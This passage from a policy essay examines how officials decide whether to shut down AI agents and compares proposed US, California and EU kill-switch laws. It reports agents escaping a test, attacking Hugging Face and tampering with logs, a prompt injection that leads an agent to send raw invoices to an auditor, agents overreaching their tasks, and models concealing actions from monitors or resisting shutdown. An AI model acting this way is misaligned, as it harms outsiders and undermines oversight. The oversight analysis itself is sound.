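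A regulator cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether a monitor will cause this problem. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings that were 80 per cent reliable helped people spot road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner. In a second experiment, equally reliable warnings gave no benefit once the errors included false alarms. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may explain only part of the difference. A regulator choosing a monitor should still ask for its false alarm rate and detection rate separately.

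### Watching for rare events

Attention also fades when nothing happens. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

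Rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. If a real emergency happens once in 1,000 days, an official might see one about every three years.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for AI agents. In this study, 36 people who knew some Python completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a defect that made the automated checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic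 functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An agency therefore can't use an official's confidence to judge whether she has looked closely enough. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

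Participants were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, officials' extra care after an incident like the Hugging Face attack may not last until the next one.

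Participants caught 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Some of that gain may have come from practice. An agency could give its officials similar feedback by slipping test alarms into their normal work and telling them afterwards which ones they had misjudged. This would also make alarms that deserve action more common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating the people who supervise agents and training them to recognise their own fatigue. They base this on earlier research on automation and don't test how much either measure helps.

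### Taking over at short notice

An official on night duty may be doing something else, or sleeping, when the alarm goes off. Researchers have studied sudden handovers most thoroughly in partly automated cars, where the driver sometimes has to take over from the system. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

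In a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, much longer than it takes to grab the wheel. Similarly, an agency would underestimate how long its duty official needs to decide whether to shut down a system if it measured only how quickly she answers the telephone.

The official will need far longer than a driver. A driver can see the road and knows what the brake does, but the official must work out what an agent has been doing, perhaps for hours, and choose between several measures. Reactor designers allow at least half an hour for decisions of that kind. The drivers' results are more useful as evidence of what shortens a handover than as an estimate of the time an official needs. Officials who have rehearsed and have no other task should be faster. The time budget should allow for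 the slowest of them, because an average doesn't show how long the decision takes on nights when nobody is ready.

### Deferring to the machine

People often give a computer's output more weight than it deserves, which is known as automation bias. It can lead them to obey a false alarm, or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. In the gauge experiment, students obeyed 35 per cent of the false alarms. When the other faulty alarm stayed silent during a failure, only 5 per cent of their responses wrongly agreed with it, but they knew it missed failures and were watching for them.

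People who trust a computer are less watchful. In 2004 researchers at City University London asked 20 mammogram readers to examine 60 cases with software that marked suspicious areas, and 19 others to examine the same cases without it. The readers who had the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers had deliberately included many such cancers, so the result doesn't mean that the software does harm in ordinary screening. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), a later paper from the same university, describes apparent over-reliance as a recognised problem in many uses of computerised decision support.

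A third party could mistake a lack of alerts for proof of safety, even if the monitor misses as many attacks as Anthropic's did in testing.

#### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person to approve important actions before taking them. Refusing is a small version of a discretionary shutdown, so experiments on approval show how well people use that power.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

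Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the harmful actions. Those who saw a display linking the user's original restriction, the exact action and the earlier steps that had led to it approved 24 per cent. They also refused more of the harmless actions, 14 per cent instead of 8, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. That trade-off is worthwhile for an official who has half an hour. A third group, which saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, approved 33 per cent of the harmful actions, so most of the improvement came from having more facts. The difference between the log and the linked display could be due to chance.

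The volunteers let through almost a quarter of the harmful actions even under favourable conditions, with half of all requests harmful. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software blocked actions without asking anyone, and one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43 to 5 per cent. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest using an automatic trigger for violations that software can trace through records.

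People who could set such rules for themselves mostly chose not to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who judged every action separately blocked 60 per cent of these, while those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked only 40 per cent.

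The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Yan worked alone and recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. But an agency drafting an automatic trigger could easily do the same by writing "refer to the duty official" wherever the decision is difficult. The trigger would then be discretionary in the same cases the agency had meant to settle beforehand.

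| Experiment | People deciding | Share of harmful or faulty work they stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 45% with a conventional prompt, 76% with linked evidence |
| Yan | 113 members of the public | 60% judging each action, 40% using their own rules |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with some Python | 39% of silent defects |

Approval probably works less well in daily use than in an experiment lasting minutes. Of the 16 agent users recruited for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. Those reports cover only failures, so they can't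 show how often a person's refusal prevented one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

Clearer displays don't always make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for people checking an agent's work on the web. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. An official should therefore ask for evidence of what an agent has changed before reading its account of how it worked.

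### Pressure on the decider

Even an official who reads the evidence correctly may hesitate to act on it. A shutdown causes visible losses that people can trace to her order, while the harm from waiting may never happen. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. An official with the same reluctance would demand more evidence than the cost formula requires. An official who expected to be blamed for a disaster might demand less, so the experiment is not enough to predict which way a particular official will err.

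Consulting colleagues helps only if they share what they know, and groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already has. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when each member held only part of the decisive evidence than when every member had all of it. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI similarly each held part of the evidence about the attack. A short deadline leaves even less time for people to bring up facts that only they know, so each participant in an emergency call should list their evidence in writing before anyone recommends a decision.

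The developer may also argue against a stop, and it could use an AI model to do so. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well models and people persuade online survey participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

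The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. A model could put about 37 checkable claims into a conversation. When the researchers limited models to the length and speed of human messages, the number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a shutdown decision would be over within hours.

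A persuader that relies on volume loses much of its advantage if the official limits how much it may submit. She could accept one short written statement from the developer, have her own staff check its main claims, and refuse to talk to the model she is considering stopping. Expertise may help a little, since the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. No participant had to make a decision with serious consequences, and a shift of a few points on a scale might not change an official's order. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, failed to talk officials out of the June order.

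### From volunteers to officials

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on overseeing AI for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Students in a laboratory lose nothing if they answer wrongly, and an hour-long session can't reproduce months of uneventful night shifts. The volunteers also faced many more emergencies than an official would. For these reasons, their error rates should not be used directly to estimate how often an official would fail.

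Which experiments are most relevant also depends on which official has the power to stop the system. A duty officer responds to alarms at unpredictable hours, so the studies of false alarms, attention and takeover apply most closely to her. A minister usually hears about an emergency from advisers who have already filtered the alarms, so the experiments on groups and persuasion apply more to his decision. Alarm fatigue would affect him mainly by keeping others from alerting him.

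Professional experience only partly protects against these errors. The software affected the mammogram readers even though they were trained for the work. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, but participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less. An agency should therefore choose duty officers who can examine the technical evidence themselves, rather than rely on their regular use of AI tools.

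Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, faced a decision of this kind on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Like the students who overrode false alarms after reading the gauge, he had evidence that did not come from the alarm. He was right, but one case can't show how often officers in his position would be right.

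## How laws and bills word the trigger

A duty officer needs legal authority to act on an alarm. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls because no American statute gave officials a power designed for shutting down AI models. There was still no such statute at the start of December. Members of Congress, California's government and Anthropic have proposed such a power, and the European Union already has one.

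Four texts are detailed enough to compare. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give the state a similar power, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, gives the conditions for using that power. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft that would let only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

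| | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee | Recommendations | Private draft | In force |
| Condition | A covered incident "has occurred" | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | Near-term risk of over $1bn in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Breach of duties, or a systemic risk in the EU |
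| Standard of proof | The Secretary's determination | Compelling evidence | A foreseeable risk, shown to a judge | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; none stated for withdrawal |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting two others | State officials | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Measures | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | The least restrictive that removes the threat | A halt to release or use | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
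| Deadline | Company reports in 15 days | Company reports in 48 hours | Outside evaluators report in 72 hours | Company reports "without undue delay" |
| Appeal | Petition in 48 hours, court review in 60 days | Court review; order stands unless a judge suspends it | Court rules before the stop | EU courts; decision stands unless they suspend it |
| Restart | None stated | When the imminent danger has passed | Depends on the court's order | None stated |

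None of the four contains an automatic trigger. Each leaves the decision to an official or a judge.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a system only if the computing power used to develop it is worth more than $100m at American cloud prices, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down altogether. The Secretary would write the detailed rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

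The revenue test could exempt the newest models. Read literally, it counts only what the company earned from that system in the previous year, so a model released in March would have no revenue to count. A court might read the test more broadly to include the company's earlier models, and the Secretary could fix this when updating the definitions each year. Anthropic's policy framework, on which it based its draft, avoids the problem by counting a developer's total AI revenue or its research spending.

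The Secretary's power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100m in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
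4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires actual harm. An official who had to wait for ten deaths would usually act too late, so the bill's preventive value depends on the other three. The first would cover an employee who blocked a shutdown instruction as well as an AI system that did so. The third could be hard to prove when it concerns a model's intention, because investigators can recover a deleted log more easily than they can establish what the model was trying to do.

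The fourth kind is very broad and has no minimum level of harm. An agent that deletes an old spreadsheet to make room for a new one may be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a model that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the word "including" introduces them, so they don't limit the definition. A Secretary looking for a reason to act could find one in many routine malfunctions. The main protection against this is the requirement that any action be proportionate.

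### The gap between an incident and a credible risk

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", he "may" order action proportionate to its nature and immediacy. The word "may" makes the trigger discretionary. The Secretary has no duty to act and no deadline for deciding, so the bill does nothing to prevent the kind of delay that led Congress to put bank regulators on a schedule.

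The words "has occurred" rule out an order based on risk alone. The bill mentions "credible risk" in its instructions for writing rules. When the Secretary decides what companies must be able to do, he has to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. The measures are throttling the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This passage does not let the Secretary order a company to use any of them.

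Some supporters have described the bill as if it let the government act on a risk alone. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the bill for empowering the government "when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the government would have to wait until the risk had produced a covered incident.

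The gap restricts mild measures most. In the earlier example, throttling was worthwhile even though the alarm had only an 8.7 per cent chance of being real. A Secretary who thinks the alarm is probably false can't honestly determine that an incident has occurred, so he couldn't order even throttling. By the time an investigation had settled the question, throttling might no longer help. The bill sets the same condition for a brief slowdown as for a complete shutdown, although a slowdown does far less harm if the alarm is false.

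The bill's broad definition of an incident narrows this gap. An attempt to evade a monitor would count as an incident, so the Secretary could act before anything worse happened. Companies would also have to be able to suspend an account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, but the bill does not clearly require them to suspend it.

Test results alone could not trigger an order either, because a dangerous capability is not an incident until the system uses it. In announcing the bill, Lieu presented it as a response to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models and called that shutdown an awkward use of export law. But a jailbreak found by researchers is hard to fit into any of the four kinds of incident, so Commerce would probably still have needed its export powers.

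An order would also take time to prepare. The Secretary has to act through the agency's director and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In the invoice case, the official on duty could have spent much of the available time trying to reach four senior people in the middle of the night. The bill does not provide for someone more junior to issue a short temporary order. The Secretary could reduce the delay by agreeing on a procedure with the other departments beforehand.

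The bill's proportionality test compares the measure with the incident but leaves out the harm the measure would do. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about companies' capabilities, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders. Suppose a model conceals one minor action from its monitor while hospitals across the country are using it to schedule operations. A shutdown would do more harm if the hospitals had no substitute, even though the incident would be the same. A court might read "proportionate" to include that harm, but it would be safer for the bill to require this explicitly.

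### Applying the bill to Hugging Face

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face might not have been a covered incident. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's agents began their attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment". Once the agents had reached the public internet and entered another company's servers, they were no longer in a controlled environment, so their conduct was arguably not red-teaming. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still under way. A court would have to decide whether an escape from a test counts as part of the test.

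The bill also might not cover the research model that did most of the damage. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released that model. A company must offer its technology to others to be covered, but the bill's definition of the technology mentions only the cost of developing it. OpenAI might therefore be covered because of its commercial models and then be responsible for its research models too. Lieu's announcement names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped, but it also says the bill deals with cases where a "deployed" model goes rogue.

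If neither obstacle applied, the attack would have met at least one of the four definitions. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, and some tried to tamper with logs, which looks like concealment. No one died, and nobody has published an estimate of damage near $100m.

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates OpenAI's admission of responsibility to 21 July and the bill's introduction to 23 July. The sponsors therefore probably wrote the testing exclusion without this kind of accident in mind. The exclusion is sensible because developers should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a federal shutdown order, but a third party might need to step in when a test harms outsiders.

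California's current law, *SB 53*, signed in 2025, has a narrower exclusion. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If the federal bill also excluded only the behaviour a test was designed to elicit, an agent's attack on its assigned targets in a test would not count as an incident, but an attack on an outside company would.

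#### The reporting clock

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The due date therefore depends on when the company became aware, and OpenAI might have done so at any of three moments. The table compares the federal deadline with the 48 hours that California's report recommends.

| Start of the clock | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 48 hours |
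|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert from the monitoring tool | 12 July | 29 June |
| 5 July, discovery that agents controlled an internal service | 20 July | 7 July |
| 20 July, discovery of Hugging Face credentials | 4 August | 22 July |

Under a 15-day deadline, no report would have been due before the attack began on 11 July, whichever date the deadline ran from. Under a 48-hour deadline, a report would have been due before the attack if the deadline ran from either of the first two dates, but only if the law counted those early warnings as reportable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought the activity was part of a test, so a duty to report known incidents would probably not have applied. A shorter deadline therefore needs a broader definition of what a company must report, perhaps including any contact between a test agent and a machine outside the test.

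The bill's investigative powers might have helped more. The Secretary could have subpoenaed the large developers' records as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the Secretary can order only the responsible company to stop, so an order would still have had to wait until that company was identified.

### Petitions, penalties and restarting

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider his own order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide. If he did not answer, the bill would treat his silence as "a determination in the negative", presumably a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore wait a week to learn that the order still stood.

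The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill's rule against suspending the order mentions only the petition to the Secretary. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, so a company with a strong case might get faster relief in court.

Keeping the order in force during a petition makes sense when an agent may be about to escape. If a petition suspended the order, a company could file one within minutes and leave the system running through the only period in which a stop would help. But a mistaken shutdown does more harm each day it lasts. An order that lapsed after a week, unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, would preserve the emergency power and limit that harm. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no condition for restarting the system. An order would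 last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, and the company would have to negotiate to find out what the Secretary wanted, as Anthropic did in June.

The bill would make a shutdown easier to reverse by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of what it did). Investigators could then examine what had happened, and the company could put the same model back into service if the alarm proved false. The company would also have to tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable. The government would have to verify compliance through an audit or inspection and report to Congress on the determination behind the order. The bill sets no deadline for that report and exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws, so the public might learn little about the evidence.

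A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20m a day. A system that earns more than $7.3bn a year brings in more than $20m a day, so the largest developers might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The Secretary would also have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the fine. The Attorney General could also sue at the Secretary's request, which would be more useful in an emergency because a judge can order the company to comply.

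Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This clause is meant to excuse small mistakes, but it could weaken the whole scheme, because a company whose shutdown switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair it. The bill requires companies to "maintain" the ability to shut down their systems but does not itself require them to test it. California's report recommends that developers demonstrate this ability, which would expose many defects before an official had to rely on the switch.

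### Leaving activation to the company

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company, not a third party, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. A News reports that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Senate has not voted the bill down, but Kennedy would need another route to pass it. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of three AI bills then under discussion.

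Kennedy's approach avoids both a federal shutdown power that officials could abuse and the delay of waiting for an outside order. But it leaves the decision to the party that would lose most from a shutdown, which will want far stronger evidence than society would. OpenAI could already stop its own evaluations before the Hugging Face attack, and a law requiring it to have a shutdown switch would not have changed its decision to restart them.

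In 2024, California's legislature passed a similar requirement in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Each developer would have set its own trigger by writing the conditions for a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after several of the largest developers opposed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but not a shutdown capability. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

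Paul objected that Kennedy's mandate was too broad. He warned that it could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds address part of this objection, since a clinic that uses an AI system would not have to build anything. But a doctor whose prescription software ran on a covered model would lose the software when the government stopped the model. Provisions on backups would therefore address Paul's concern better than a higher revenue threshold, because the largest models are also the ones most people depend on. The federal bill lists moving to a backup or an earlier version among its graduated measures, but only as something for the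 Secretary to consider requiring.

### A fixed limit on computing power

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill closest to an automatic trigger, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety and review process was running. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a separate provision would permanently ban superintelligence. Both versions are in committee.

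Nobody would have to judge whether an emergency existed. Officials could not postpone the pause, which answers Kydland and Prescott's worry about officials who wait. A developer can also count operations during training, so it can tell before the system exists whether the condition has been met.

This trigger has a weakness, because computing power is a poor measure of danger. As engineers learn to train models more efficiently, a dangerous model may need fewer operations, and a company could aim for a total just under the limit. The condition would also stop harmless large models. A crude measure is easier to justify for deciding which models to scrutinize than for deciding which to stop, and the EU's AI Act uses the same number only for scrutiny. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so the developer has to assess risks and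 report serious incidents but may keep the model running.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The delay would block that one use without any finding that the model was dangerous, and would give testers time to examine it. Amodei also proposed letting the government block models it considers unsafe. Casar replied that the country needed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

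### California's emergency order

Newsom's office released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Officials could act before an incident if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control.

The two halves of that condition could work very differently. Under "compelling evidence of a serious risk", an official can act when the evidence is good but the probability of disaster is modest. For example, she might have excellent evidence that a model has a one in five chance of escaping. In the earlier example, a shutdown at that probability was well justified. But if a court took "compelling evidence of an imminent threat" to mean that the disaster must be more likely than not, the official would have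 to let that model run.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises California's proposal and a federal one for relying on "standards of judgment, not measurements". Klaassen and Frazier make the same objection to kill-switch proposals in general. A standard based on judgement can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, which a list of measurements may not. But a company can't prepare for a standard if it learns what the standard means only when the order arrives. The state could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, and saying which action each would normally justify.

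California's proposal is more specific about limits. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance. According to press accounts, an order would take effect immediately and remain in force during court review, though a developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. That request would go to someone who had no part in the order, unlike a petition under the federal bill.

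The restart condition is still open to dispute. Danger may stop being imminent just because the system is off. If that is enough to end the order, the company could restart a model whose fault nobody had found, as OpenAI did in July. If the developer must first show that it has removed the cause, the stop could last for weeks. The law should specify who has to prove that the condition has been met. It is reasonable for the state to act first in an emergency, but a developer that wants to resume has the best access to the evidence. The burden could therefore move to the developer once the state has shown a factual basis for its order.

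CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Letting the company act first avoids needless orders and leaves the work to the engineers who know the system best. But in June, the government spent more than four hours trying to get Anthropic to act voluntarily. For a faster emergency, the trigger would need a time limit, such as 15 minutes, after which silence or delay counted as refusal.

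CalMatters also reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. SB 53 already sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the change would matter more for other incidents, provided the state also widened the definition of a critical safety incident. CalMatters notes that the current definition mostly requires deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and few of the breaches of 2026 would qualify. Newsom had asked his agencies to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

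These are still recommendations, and California cannot order an immediate shutdown of an AI model under this scheme until the legislature acts. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with lawmakers to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Europe's slower powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

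The wording sets a stricter condition for the milder measure. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the article states no such condition for withdrawal. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary, and EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission could not choose withdrawal merely to avoid an evaluation. Even so, a clearer text would require more evidence for withdrawal than for mitigation.

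The procedure suits a model with worrying test results better than an agent that is breaking into a server. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The article sets no timetable measured in hours. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face would raise much the same question in Brussels as in Washington, namely whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into something the law covers.

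The British government refused an amendment on shutting down data centres. One advantage of such a power over the American bills is that an official could go straight to the company that controls the machines, even if the developer was abroad or unwilling to help. But it would be much blunter, because a data centre may run hospital records and bank payments alongside the suspect model. The official would also need to know which building to disconnect. The power is therefore best kept for cases where the developer cannot or will not stop the model itself.

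### Misuse and false assurance

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that officials could misuse a shutdown power and that a switch would give false assurance. Both dangers are real, but the bills address them to different degrees.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act respond reasonably to concerns about misuse: the government shut down two models in June without any law written for the purpose, so rejecting the bill would leave officials with a power that has even fewer limits. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and his bill adds an incident requirement, a test of proportionality, a report to Congress and a route to court. However, it doesn't restrict the use of export controls, so a government that couldn't prove a covered incident could still use that looser power. The new safeguards would therefore apply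 only if officials chose to act under the bill.

Anthropic's draft would close that route by barring every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and by requiring Commerce to persuade a judge first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after what happened in June, but its point about overlapping powers is sound. The court requirement would delay a suspension, because although judges can issue temporary orders within hours, officials would first have to assemble a case. The draft's 72-hour deadline for outside evaluators to report an imminent risk would be much too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

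Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1bn in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's trigger requires only a near-term risk of such harm, so it could still apply, but the lack of past cases suggests that officials would rarely meet it. Where a stop needs a judge's approval, the law could also let an official issue a brief emergency order alone, valid for perhaps a day. The judge would then decide whether to extend it.

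The worry about false assurance is harder to address through better wording. Lieu's announcement cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That capability guarantees little if the evidence comes late, the model has copied itself elsewhere, or other people have downloaded copies of it. Under the federal bill, the Secretary must consider how companies release model weights when defining which systems the bill covers, but a definition can't give a developer control over those copies.

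The title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Thierer's objections do. A switch could do serious harm if an attacker, or an AI system, learned to operate it. Anyone who could imitate the Secretary's order might disable a model that power companies and hospitals relied on. This risk is a reason to authenticate orders, test backups and prefer switches that act on one system at a time. It is a weaker argument against having any switch, because developers already need a way to stop their own systems.

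### Which law would apply

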